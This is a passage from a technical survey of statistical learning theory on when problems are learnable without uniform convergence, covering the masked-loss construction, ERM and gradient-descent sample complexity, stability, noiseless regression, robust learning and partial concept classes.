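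If the loss depends on $w$ only through its inner product with a bounded input, as in ordinary linear classification, uniform convergence holds at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. A good learner in every dimension is therefore not enough to separate learnability from uniform convergence, and the loss must also depend on $w$ in a more complex way.

### A coordinate that no example shows

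Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed such a loss from the problem of finding the centre of a cloud of points when some measurements are missing. A data point consists of a point $x$ in the ball and a mask $\alpha$, which has a 1 for every coordinate that the learner can see and a 0 for every hidden one. The loss is the distance to $x$ in the visible coordinates:

$$\ell\big(w,(x,\alpha)\big)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\alpha_i\,(w_i-x_i)^2}.$$

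Now let $x$ always be the origin, and let each coordinate be visible independently with probability $1/2$. The origin is the best candidate because it has zero loss on every data point.

A given coordinate stays hidden in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$. The coordinates are independent, so at least one stays hidden in all $n$ examples with probability $1-(1-2^{-n})^d$. With $n=10$ this is 63 per cent in dimension 1,024 and 99.99 per cent in dimension 10,000.

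Suppose coordinate $j$ stays hidden, and let $e_j$ be the candidate with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Its average loss on the sample is 0, so ERM may output it. Coordinate $j$ is visible in a new example with probability $1/2$, so the expected loss of $e_j$ is $1/2$, and so is the gap between its average and expected loss. In any dimension, the SGD guarantee is 0.32 for ten examples and 0.1 for a hundred. With a hundred examples, some ERM rule still has an excess loss of $1/2$ if the dimension is well above $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. In infinitely many dimensions, some coordinate stays hidden with probability one at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails.

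The origin also has zero average loss, so a lucky way of breaking ties would still succeed. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss,

$$0.01\sum_i2^{-i}(w_i-1)^2,$$

which pulls every coordinate weakly towards 1. The new loss is strictly convex, so its average over the sample has only one minimiser. Nothing in the sample opposes the pull on the hidden coordinate $j$. Without the restriction to the ball, the minimiser would have $w_j=1$ and hence a length of at least 1. Within the ball, the minimiser $\hat w$ therefore lies on the surface, with length exactly 1. Its expected loss is at least

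$$\mathbb E\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\alpha_i\hat w_i^2}\ \ge\ \mathbb E\sum_i\alpha_i\hat w_i^2=\tfrac12\sum_i\hat w_i^2=\tfrac12,$$

because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least that number. The expected loss of the origin is at most 0.01. The only ERM thus has an excess loss of at least 0.49, while SGD still learns the problem.

The failure is delicate, however, because a candidate whose average loss is exponentially close to the minimum, rather than equal to it, can still do well, as Burla and Livni (2026) point out in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With ten examples, there is a 91 per cent chance that the sample shows each of the first 100 coordinates at least once. The pull on the remaining coordinates is then so weak that the average loss of the origin exceeds the minimum by less than $10^{-32}$. That difference is too small to detect in ordinary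 computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits.

### Three rates

The masked loss needs about $2^n$ dimensions because it uses a separate perpendicular direction for every possible bad candidate. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to order $n$ by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. A $d$-dimensional space has room for a set $U$ of at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors whose inner products with each other are at most $1/2$. A data point is now a random subset $V$ of $U$, which includes each vector with probability $1/2$, and the loss is

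$$\ell(w,V)=\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\langle v,w\rangle\Big\}.$$

At a vector $v$ in $U$, the loss is 1 if $V$ contains $v$ and $1/2$ otherwise, so the expected loss is $3/4$. The origin always has loss $1/2$. If $n\le d/6$ (for example, 10 examples in 60 dimensions), then with probability above $1/2$ some $v$ belongs to none of the sampled subsets. The average loss of this $v$ on the sample is $1/2$, the least possible, so ERM may output it, with an excess loss of $1/4$.

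The same vectors show how slowly uniform convergence occurs. For each $v$, the fraction of sampled subsets that contain it is an average of $n$ coin tosses. The probability that a single average differs from $1/2$ by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $n\varepsilon^2$. But there are $2^{d/6}$ averages, and at least one will differ by more than $\varepsilon$ unless $n$ is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$.

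ERM does better, because it fails only if a bad candidate looks as good on the sample as the best one. If each subset includes each vector with probability $2\varepsilon$, the excess loss of a vector is $\varepsilon$. Some vector is then missing from every sampled subset until $n$ reaches order $d/\varepsilon$. Feldman left open whether ERM could need more examples than this. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that order $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are always enough for ERM, up to logarithmic factors.

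Their proof subtracts from each loss its tangent at the best candidate $w^*$. Suppose that $w^*$ lies inside the ball, and write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss at $w^*$. The remainder is

$$D_z(w)=\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z)-\langle g_z,w-w^*\rangle .$$

By convexity, the gap between the loss at $w$ and its tangent at the minimum is never negative. Its expected value is exactly the excess loss of $w$, because the gradients $g_z$ average to zero at the minimum. A bounded, non-negative quantity with mean $2\varepsilon$ has a sample average below $\varepsilon$ with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $\varepsilon n$, not in $\varepsilon^2n$. In the same way, it takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$ from one with probability $2\varepsilon$. Applying this bound to a grid of about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ candidates that covers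 the ball gives the $d/\varepsilon$ examples. The tangents are linear in $w$, so controlling them takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples in any dimension.

With constants and logarithms left out, the rates compare as follows for $d=1{,}000$:

| | Gap or excess loss | At $n=10{,}000$ | Examples needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.32 | 10,000,000 |
| Worst ERM rule | $d/n+1/\sqrt n$ | 0.11 | 110,000 |
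| SGD | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.01 | 10,000 |

If $d$ is at most $\sqrt n$, every ERM rule matches the SGD rate up to logarithmic factors, although uniform convergence is slower. At $d=n=10{,}000$, the guarantees for uniform convergence and for the worst ERM rule are both vacuous, but the SGD guarantee is still 0.01.

Feldman also showed that the lower bound of order $d$ for ERM holds even for losses with slowly changing gradients, and for losses computable in time proportional to $d$. If the losses stay between 0 and 1 but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail at every sample size on a two-dimensional disc. Feldman places many points around the rim and gives each data point a loss that is zero almost everywhere and rises sharply to 1 at a random subset of them. With enough rim points, there is always one with zero loss on the whole sample, so ERM can choose it. Other learners solve all such problems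 on the disc with order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms.

The separation disappears if a cube replaces the ball and the losses are Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any coordinate. Every learner then needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, about as many as uniform convergence needs.

### From one output to many

In the matrix problems of Magen and Shamir, the losses come from a linear predictor $Wx$ learned from inputs $x$. These problems therefore avoid a common criticism of stochastic convex optimisation as a model of learning, that it contains no predictions because each loss attaches directly to a parameter. The number of outputs determines how these problems behave.

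With one output, this is the linear case above, and uniform convergence takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples whatever the centre $W_0$ of the class. With many outputs and $W_0=0$, Magen and Shamir show that uniform convergence still holds at a rate that does not depend on the size of the matrix, but for some Lipschitz functions of the output it needs a number of examples exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a non-zero $W_0$, even this guarantee can fail, as their convex construction showed. For uniform convergence to fail at accuracy 0.01, that construction uses a $W_0$ that stretches no vector by more than a factor of 0.06.

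Schliserman and Koren cover the cases between one output and many. They show that the worst ERM rule with $k$ outputs needs on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples. This is consistent with the bound of Carmon and colleagues, which multiplies the dimension only by $1/\varepsilon$, because the dimension in their bound is the total number of parameters, and the hard matrices have about as many columns as there are examples. For a thousand outputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that makes roughly $10^8$ parameters, so their bound is about $10^9$ examples, far more than the 100,000 that ERM needs.

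### When every near-minimiser fails

In Feldman's problems the origin always has the least average loss, so some ERM rule succeeds. He asked whether a problem in order $n$ dimensions could have a single minimiser that does badly, and whether that minimiser's average loss could be clearly lower than that of every good candidate. Burla and Livni answered both questions in February 2026. For every $n$ they construct a problem in dimension $6n$ where, with probability at least $1/2$, every candidate whose average loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess loss above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, the dimension is 60,000 and the distance from the minimum is one in a million, up to a constant factor.

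Adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss cannot pull the minimiser towards a bad vector. Linear losses satisfy uniform convergence, so the average pull on the sample is close to the expected pull, which cannot point to a bad vector because bad vectors depend on the sample.

Burla and Livni instead divide the coordinates of $w$ into a message part of $2n$ coordinates and a code part of $4n$. There are $2n$ possible data points, so the sample misses at least half of them. A linear term makes the minimiser's message part record which data points the sample contains. A convex function of both parts then decreases as the code part moves towards a codeword that corresponds to this record. The codewords come from an error-correcting code and play the role of Feldman's vectors. The codeword for this record has the least average loss on the sample but a high loss on every data point outside the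 sample.

With Burla and Livni's parameters, the fixed excess loss that the proof guarantees is less than 0.0001. The SGD guarantee of $1/\sqrt n$ is smaller than that only for samples of several hundred million examples, so the theorem is about how the quantities scale, not about problems of ordinary size.

Some researchers suggest that trained networks predict well because a typical solution that fits the data does so. On Burla and Livni's problem, choosing at random among the candidates that fit best would fail, even though the problem is convex and SGD learns it. They point out that this is one constructed problem and that other convex problems may behave better. A learner that succeeds on it must leave its average loss on the training data measurably above the minimum. A gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, since on every convex problem some candidate within that margin of the minimum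 does well. For 10,000 examples, the largest margin within which every candidate can fail is therefore between about 0.000001 and 0.01.

### Gradient descent on the whole sample

SGD uses each example once, whereas full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of the average loss over the whole sample at every step. It takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ and outputs the average of the points it visits. The output's average loss on the sample is within order $\eta+1/(\eta T)$ of the minimum. One might expect a method this simple that starts at the origin to avoid the strange minimisers in these constructions.

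Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with the standard step size $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ and about as many steps $T$ as examples $n$, the excess loss of gradient descent can be of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$, the same as for the worst ERM rule. Earlier work had shown only that the number of examples must grow with $\log d$, and later with $\sqrt d$. Livni adds to Feldman's loss a function whose gradients gradually raise the coordinates of the bad candidate, so gradient descent moves from the origin to a point that fits the sample but does badly on new data.

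Other settings avoid this. Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar had bounded the expected excess loss by order

$$\frac1{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}n .$$

With $T=n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$, each of these quantities equals $1/\sqrt n$. For a thousand examples, that means a million steps of a thousand gradients each, or a billion gradients, while SGD gets the same guarantee from a thousand. Full-batch gradient descent needs this many steps, up to a constant factor. Livni shows that in a large enough dimension its excess loss can be at least of order $\eta\sqrt T+1/(\eta T)$. The product of these two terms is $1/\sqrt T$, so both can be at most $\varepsilon$ only if $T\ge1/\varepsilon^4$, which is $n^2$ when $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$.

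Very small steps keep $\eta\sqrt T$ small even in long training, and Livni's bound does not exclude success in that case. Burla and Livni close part of this gap. For $d=6n$ and $\eta T>\sqrt n$, they prove that the excess loss can be of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\eta T/n^{3/2}},\,1\Big\}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ examples and constants ignored, this lower bound and the term $\eta T/n$ in the upper bound both equal 0.01 at $\eta T=100$. At $\eta T=10{,}000$ the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is vacuous. At $\eta T=1{,}000{,}000$ gradient descent fails. Before this result, the only proof that long training causes failure at small step sizes required a number of steps exponential in $n$. For losses whose gradients change slowly, the question is still open.

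### Stability, and what regularisation does

Uniform convergence controls every candidate at once. Algorithmic stability concerns only the learner's own output and how much it depends on any single example. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with example $z_i$ replaced by a fresh draw $z_i'$. A rule $A$ is stable with rate $\beta(n)$ if, for all samples and replacements and every data point $z$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),z\big)-\ell\big(A(S),z\big)\Big|\le\beta(n).$$

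A stable rule cannot have an average loss far below its expected loss. The fresh draw $z_i'$ has the same distribution as $z_i$, so the loss of $A(S)$ on its own example $z_i$ has the same expectation as the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$. Hence

$$\mathbb E\big[L_D(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(A(S),z_i'\big)-\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),z_i'\big)\Big]\le\beta(n).$$

No supremum over the class appears.

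ERM is unstable on the masked loss. Suppose that $j$ is the only coordinate hidden in all ten training examples, so that ERM with the added pull outputs $e_j$. If one example is replaced, the new one shows coordinate $j$ with probability $1/2$. In that case ERM no longer outputs $e_j$, and its loss on a data point that shows only coordinate $j$ falls from about 1 to about 0.

Regularisation repairs this. Instead of the average loss alone, the learner minimises

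$$L_S(w)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

The penalty gives the objective a sharp minimum $\hat w$. A candidate at distance $r$ from $\hat w$ has an objective at least $\lambda r^2/2$ higher. Replacing one example changes one loss out of $n$, so it can make a candidate at distance $r$ look better by at most $2r/n$, relative to $\hat w$. The new minimiser therefore satisfies $\lambda r^2/2\le2r/n$, or $r\le4/(\lambda n)$. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the rule is stable with the same rate. The penalty itself costs at most $\lambda/2$, and the expected excess loss is at most

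$$\frac\lambda2+\frac4{\lambda n}=\sqrt{8/n}\quad\text{for }\lambda=\sqrt{8/n},$$

or 0.028 for 10,000 examples. On the masked loss with the added pull, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ keeps a hidden coordinate number 100 below $10^{-30}$.

Regularisation works here because of the curvature of the penalty. Textbooks often explain it as a way of restricting the learner to a small class, such as predictors with short weight vectors, on which uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this explanation fails here, since the masked loss still has a gap of $r/2$ in a ball of any radius $r$. No fixed radius works for every distribution, either. If the centre $x$ is always the origin, the radius has to shrink to 0, and if $x$ is always $e_1$, it has to approach 1. Another common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, adds no curvature, and Feldman's lower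 bound of order $d$ still holds when it is used.

ERM learns without added regularisation when the loss itself is strongly convex. One example is the masked loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda$ fixed, which ERM learns at a rate of order $1/(\lambda n)$ by the stability argument. Uniform convergence still fails for this loss, because the empirical and population risks of $t\,e_j$ differ by $t/2$ when coordinate $j$ is hidden in every sample point.

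The same example shows that Vapnik's strict consistency is too strict, because ERM learns the problem without satisfying it. Let $\lambda=1/2$ and consider only the candidates with an expected loss of at least 0.1. These include $0.2\,e_j$, which has an expected loss of 0.11 but an average loss on the sample of only 0.01. The least average loss among these candidates therefore never approaches their least expected loss, so strict consistency fails.

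### A stable rule for every learnable problem

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, in Vapnik's general setting, a problem is learnable if and only if some rule is both stable and asymptotically an ERM. A rule is asymptotically an ERM if the expected difference between its average loss on the sample and the minimum possible on that sample goes to zero as the sample grows, at a common rate for all distributions.

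One direction has a one-line proof. The expected loss of a stable rule is at most its average loss plus $\beta(n)$. Its average loss is close to the minimum, which is at most the average loss of the best candidate.

Conversely, any learner that works can be made stable by running it on only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples. With 10,000 examples, the new rule uses 100, and replacing any of the other 9,900 doesn't change its output. If losses lie between $-1$ and 1, the new rule is stable with rate $2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.02 in this case, and it still learns, though more slowly.

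It remains to show that the new rule nearly minimises the average loss on the sample $S$. The learner succeeds under every distribution, including the uniform distribution on $S$. When it is run on about $n^{1/4}$ random draws from $S$, its output therefore has nearly the least average loss on $S$. So few draws rarely repeat an example, and without repeats they are distributed like a sample from $D$, so the output also has nearly the least expected loss. The rest of $S$ serves as fresh test data, so the output's average loss on $S$ is close to its expected loss. The least average loss on $S$ is therefore close to the least expected loss. The new rule's average loss is close to its expected loss for the same reason, and hence close to the least average loss.

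For ERM the equivalence is sharper. In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, the conference version of this work, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues measure stability by how much the loss on a training example changes when that example is deleted. For ERM, this loss never decreases. They prove that ERM learns a problem exactly when the average increase goes to zero at a rate common to all distributions. Uniform convergence implies this kind of stability, but ERM is also stable on the masked loss with curvature, where uniform convergence fails.

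The theorem guarantees that a stable rule exists, but not that every successful rule is stable. Let the candidates be the finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 if the set contains the data point and 0 otherwise. Consider the rule that outputs the sample itself if all its numbers differ, and the empty set if any number repeats. On a continuous distribution, its average loss on the sample is 1 and its expected loss is 0. On a distribution concentrated on a few numbers, repeats soon occur and the rule outputs the empty set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this rule learns the problem under every distribution, although it is unstable and far from minimising the average loss. The rule that always outputs the empty set also learns the problem and is stable, as the theorem requires.

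In principle, stability yields a universal learner. For a given $n$, one can search over all functions from samples to probability distributions over candidates and pick the one with the smallest sum of two worst-case quantities: its excess average loss and the effect of replacing one example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this procedure learns every learnable problem, but the search is far too large to be practical. They leave open whether learnability in the general setting has a combinatorial test, like the VC dimension, that would not require finding a learner first.

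A rule that learns on average can also be less reliable here than in classification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem that every ERM rule learns, with two good candidates and infinitely many bad ones whose excess loss is 1. ERM picks a bad candidate only when $n$ fair coin tosses split exactly evenly and a second set of tosses does not. The probability of this is about 0.8 per cent for 10,000 examples and falls only like $1/\sqrt n$. In a binary class of finite VC dimension, the probability of an error this large falls exponentially. A learner can recover similar reliability by dividing the sample into several parts, running ERM on all but one, and choosing the output that does best on the remaining part.

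## Separations with two labels or one real output

The separations so far have used infinitely many labels, outputs with infinitely many coordinates, or candidates that make no predictions. With a different loss or a different assumption about the data, a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence even when every prediction is a single number or a yes or no.

### A set hidden in the digits

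In noiseless regression, some member of the class gives the exact value at every point, and the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true value. Let the points be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for every finite set $A$ of points define

$$f_A(x)=\tfrac34\,\mathbf 1[x\in A]+c(A),\qquad c(A)=\tfrac18\sum_{k\in A}2^{-k}.$$

The code $c(A)$ is the same at every point and always below $1/8$, and its binary digits list the members of $A$. For $A=\{1,3\}$ the code is 0.078125, so the function is 0.828125 at the points 1 and 3 and 0.078125 everywhere else. A learner that sees the value 0.828125 at any point can subtract 0.75 and multiply by 8 to get 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, so $A=\{1,3\}$. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of this kind and credits it to *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued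 Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994).

All values lie between 0 and $7/8$. An online learner can therefore predict $7/16$ in the first round, determine $A$ from the revealed value, and predict every later value exactly. Its total loss is at most $7/16$, however many rounds are played.

The fat-shattering dimension is still infinite at every scale up to $1/4$, because $f_A$ is at least $3/4$ on $A$ and below $1/8$ elsewhere, and $A$ can be any finite set. Uniform convergence fails as it did for the multiclass functions $h_A$. Suppose the target is $f_\varnothing$, which is 0 everywhere, the sample has 50 points drawn from 1,000 equally likely points, and $A$ is the set of points missing from the sample. The average loss of $f_A$ on the sample is only $c(A)$, but its expected loss is higher by at least $0.95\times\frac34\approx0.71$. Both Rademacher complexities are at least $3/8$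 for every sample size.

In multiclass classification, whenever uniform convergence fails, some ERM rule fails too. But here every ERM rule succeeds after one example, because the target is the only hypothesis that fits that example exactly. Attias and colleagues show that uniform convergence, learnability by every ERM rule, and learnability are three different properties in noiseless regression.

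However, ERM succeeds only with unlimited precision. If the 1,000 points are numbered 101 to 1,100, the code of any set of them is below $10^{-31}$. The bad $f_A$ then fits the sample so closely that it is indistinguishable from the target in ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Why noise destroys the code

For bounded real-valued functions, the agnostic theorem makes learnability equivalent to uniform convergence, which the functions $f_A$ lack, so no learner can learn them from arbitrary data. For example, suppose an adversary chooses $A$ from the points 101 to 1,100 by coin tosses and rounds every value to $3/4$ or 0. The loss of $f_A$ is still below $10^{-31}$ on every example, but the labels no longer contain the code. At each unseen point the label is 0 or $3/4$ with equal probability, so any learner's expected loss there is at least $3/8$. After 50 examples, its expected excess loss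 is at least 0.35. For larger samples, the adversary uses more points, with higher numbers.

Random noise has the same effect. Suppose each value carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The learner can average many observations to estimate the code, but the tenth digit changes it by only $2^{-13}$, so reading ten digits takes about 6,700 examples, and each further digit takes four times as many. If the distribution is on points numbered above 100, reading the useful digits takes far too many examples to be feasible. Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the noise, a class is learnable from noisy values if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Some condition is necessary, because if the noise always equaled $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, the learner could recover the exact code from the midpoint of two observations with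 opposite noise.

Noise is less harmful for the multiclass functions $h_A$, whose labels encode the set $A$, because it replaces only some labels and a learner can still identify $A$ from a single intact one. In regression, noise can change every value slightly, which is enough to erase the code from all of them.

Anderson and Benedikt (2025) prove in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* that replacing a class with averages of its predictors preserves agnostic learnability but can destroy noiseless learnability. The functions $f_A$ give an example. Take any finite set $A$ that does not contain the point 1, and mix $f_A$ with $f_{A\cup\{1\}}$, giving the second function weight $1-16\,c(A)$. At every point from 2 onwards, the mixture equals $13/16$ on $A$ and $1/16$ off $A$, whatever $A$ is. The codes cancel, so the mixtures are as hard to learn as the class of all finite sets,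 even from exact values.

### What determines the total loss without noise

Since the fat-shattering dimension does not characterize noiseless learnability, Attias and colleagues replace it. For the online game, they consider trees whose nodes carry a point and two possible values, and add up the differences between the two values along each path. The online dimension is the largest sum that an adversary can guarantee on every path. The best possible total loss is between half this dimension and the full dimension. For the functions $f_A$ the dimension is $7/8$, since the first value determines the rest, and the total loss of the learner above is exactly half of that.

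Their batch dimension is based on a leave-one-out test, in which a learner predicts a function's value at one of $n$ points from its values at the others. The dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the largest $n$ for which there are $n$ points such that, for every learner, some function in the class makes the predictions wrong by more than $\gamma$ at over a third of the points. A class is learnable without noise exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale. For the functions $f_A$ the dimension is 1, because the value at one point determines the value at any other.

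Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, study when more natural classes have a finite total loss. For functions on a $d$-dimensional cube with bounded slope and the loss $|\hat y-y|^q$, the total loss can be kept finite exactly when $q>d$. A learner can achieve this by copying the value at the nearest earlier point. That point can be at a distance of about $2^{-k}$ in only about $2^{kd}$ rounds, and the loss in each is at most about $2^{-kq}$, so the total is at most about the sum of $2^{k(d-q)}$ over all $k$, which is finite when $q>d$. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee a finite total loss when $q\le d$. For functions of one variable, the total squared loss therefore stays bounded over any number of rounds $T$, but the total absolute loss grows like $\log T$.

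Uniform convergence holds for these functions, so they do not give a separation, but they show how strongly the result depends on the loss. Small neural networks show this even more clearly. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,wx+b)$. The difference of two such units can be 0 up to some point $a$, rise to a small height $\delta$, and stay there. Under the zero-one loss, an adversary that answers 0 or $\delta$ can defeat every learner with the same binary search as for thresholds, and it can continue for any number of rounds by making $\delta$ small enough. But with $\delta=2^{-21}$, which is enough for twenty rounds, a learner that always predicts 0 has a total squared loss below $10^{-11}$. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that for networks of $k$ units with bounded weights and $d$ inputs, the total squared loss is at most of order $k^2\log^4d$.

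Their general method integrates the logarithm of the covering number over all radii. Any two of the functions $f_A$ differ by more than $5/8$ at some point, so no finite set approximates the class closely and the method gives no bound.

### Test points that an adversary can alter

The next separation has two labels and random training data, but an adversary alters the points at test time. Each point $x$ has a set $U(x)$ of altered versions, such as all photographs that differ from $x$ by a small change in each pixel. The robust loss of $h$ on $(x,y)$ is 1 if $h(z)\ne y$ for some $z$ in $U(x)$, and 0 otherwise. The robust loss class contains these losses for all $h$ in $\mathcal H$. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) write in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that all the earlier guarantees they knew of relied on uniform convergence for this class or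 for a substitute loss.

"VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly" shows that uniform convergence of the robust loss can fail even when $\mathcal H$ has VC dimension 1. For any $m$, take $m$ points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ whose sets of altered versions do not overlap. For every subset $B$ of these points, the class has one member $h_B$, which labels everything $+1$ except for one altered version of each point in $B$. No two members share an exception. The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points in the domain can receive all four labellings. If both are exceptions of the same member, every member gives them the same label, and otherwise no member labels both $-1$. But the robust loss of $h_B$ on $(x_i,+1)$ is 1 exactly when $x_i$ is in $B$, so the robust loss class produces every pattern on the $m$ points.

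With this construction, every proper learner fails, not just ERM. Suppose there are 300 such points and the class contains only the members with exceptions near exactly 100 of them. The data come uniformly from 200 of the points, all labelled $+1$, and some member has no exceptions near any of these 200. The learner sees 100 examples, which do not reveal which of the unseen points belong to the distribution. Whatever member it outputs has exceptions near 100 points, and on average at least 50 of these belong to the distribution, so the expected robust error is at least 25 per cent. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes of all sizes into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. For the class of fixed size, the constant predictor $+1$ makes no errors, but it does not belong to the class.

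They also prove that for every class of finite VC dimension $d$ and every choice of the sets $U(x)$, an improper learner succeeds. It works as follows:

1. For every small group of training examples, of order $d$ in size, find a member that is right on all altered versions of those examples. This gives a finite list of predictors.
2. Gather all altered versions of the whole sample. There may be infinitely many, but the list labels them in only finitely many ways, so one representative of each kind is enough.
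3. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the representatives that earlier predictors got wrong, to choose predictors from the list whose majority vote is right on all of them.

Boosting needs a predictor from the list that errs on less than a third of the weight, however the weights fall. The ordinary VC theorem supplies one, so the proof uses uniform convergence for the zero-one loss but never for the robust loss. A further step reduces the vote to a small number of predictors. The final predictor then depends on only $k$ of the $m$ training examples, and the rest serve as test data. This is a sample compression argument, and it bounds the robust error, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

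$$\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

For $k=50$, $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 4.7 per cent. However, $k$ is of order $d\,d^*$, where $d^*$ is the VC dimension after points and predictors exchange roles, and $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$. The list in step 1 also has about $m^d$ entries, so the algorithm is practical only for very small $d$. The guarantee extends to the agnostic case, where it requires order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples instead of $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

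The VC dimension of the robust loss class can be much larger than the VC dimension $d$ of the hypothesis class only if points have many altered versions. If every $U(x)$ has at most $r$ elements, the labels of $mr$ points determine the robust losses on $m$ examples, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the robust loss class can shatter $m$ examples only if $2^m\le(emr/d)^d$. With $d=1$ and $r=1000$, its VC dimension is at most 15. The construction reaches 10, since shattering $m$ points this way takes $2^{m-1}$ exceptions near each point. For uniform convergence to keep failing as $m$ grows, the number of altered versions has to grow exponentially with $m$, as the number of labels does in multiclass learning.

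Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can replace any point with any other, only the two constant predictors can be robustly correct. In the realizable case, one example then identifies the correct constant, even if $\mathcal H$ contains all functions. For real-valued predictors, Idan Attias's doctoral thesis similarly reports that finite fat-shattering dimension is sufficient for robust learning. Proper learners succeed when the class is convex, but some nonconvex classes require improper learners.

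### Predictors that are undefined on some points

A concept class can encode an assumption about the data if its members are undefined on the points that the assumption excludes. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of such classes for two labels. In the realizable case, for every finite sample from the distribution, some member of the class is defined on all the sample's points and labels them correctly. An undefined output at a test point counts as an error. The VC and Littlestone dimensions are defined as usual, using only the labels 0 and 1.

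The main natural example of a partial class is linear classification with a margin. The points lie in a ball of radius $R$, and a gap of width at least $2\gamma$ separates the two labels. Each function in the class is undefined in the gap. The VC and Littlestone dimensions are both of order $R^2/\gamma^2$ whatever the dimension of the space, whereas the VC dimension of the class of all half-spaces grows with it. For $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, $R^2/\gamma^2$ is 100. The perceptron (1958) learns the margin problem online with order $R^2/\gamma^2$ mistakes, although it outputs ordinary half-spaces.

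A smaller example shows how badly ERM can do. Each member of the class gives the label 0 to 500 of 1,000 points and is undefined on the rest. No member gives the label 1, so the VC dimension is 0, and a learner that always answers 0 is never wrong. A proper learner, such as ERM, must leave 500 points undefined. If the target is random, a proper learner that sees 50 examples has an expected error of at least 47 per cent. The loss class produces every pattern of right and wrong on any 500 points, so its VC dimension is at least 500.

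Alon, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a partial class is batch learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in both the realizable and the agnostic case. The same is true of ordinary classes, but the proof for partial classes cannot use uniform convergence. Their learner is improper and reuses the whole training sample for each new test point.

In the example with 1,000 points, ERM can be made to work by running it on the class whose only member is the constant 0. Not every learnable partial class can be replaced by an ordinary class of finite VC dimension that fits the same samples. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues construct a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every ordinary class that fits all the samples it fits has infinite VC dimension. They also show that for some partial class of VC dimension 1, every ordinary class has an ERM rule that fails to learn the partial class.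 Any learner that succeeds on such a class, and whose outputs are defined everywhere, must choose them from a set of infinite VC dimension. So uniform convergence fails both for the original class and for any class that could replace it.

The failure grows slowly with the number of points. On $n$ points, a partial class of VC dimension $d$ always has a substitute with at most $n^{O(d\log n)}$ members. Aiyer and colleagues use this bound in their proof for real-valued functions. The construction uses a learner that guesses the label of each point in order and is corrected only where the target is defined and the guess is wrong. The positions of the corrections determine the whole sequence of labels, so if there are never more than $k$ corrections, the substitute needs only one member for each set of at most $k$ positions. Guessing by a suitable weighted vote keeps $k$ to order $d\log n$. For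 the hard class, every substitute on $n$ points has VC dimension at least about $\log n$.

The hard class comes from results in communication complexity, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues concede that their proof gives little insight into its structure. They suspected, but did not prove, that the margin class also lacks a good substitute. A proof of this would give a more informative example, since people use margin classifiers in practice.

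Though ERM fails as a learning rule for partial classes, a much weaker procedure is enough to learn them. In *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024), this procedure takes labelled examples and returns only whether some member of the class fits them all. On realizable data, a learner can succeed with polynomially many calls to it and a sample of order $d^3$ up to logarithmic factors. The paper also shows that some classes for noiseless regression have one-inclusion-graph dimension 1 (the leave-one-out dimension above), yet no learner can learn them with finitely many calls to an ERM procedure.

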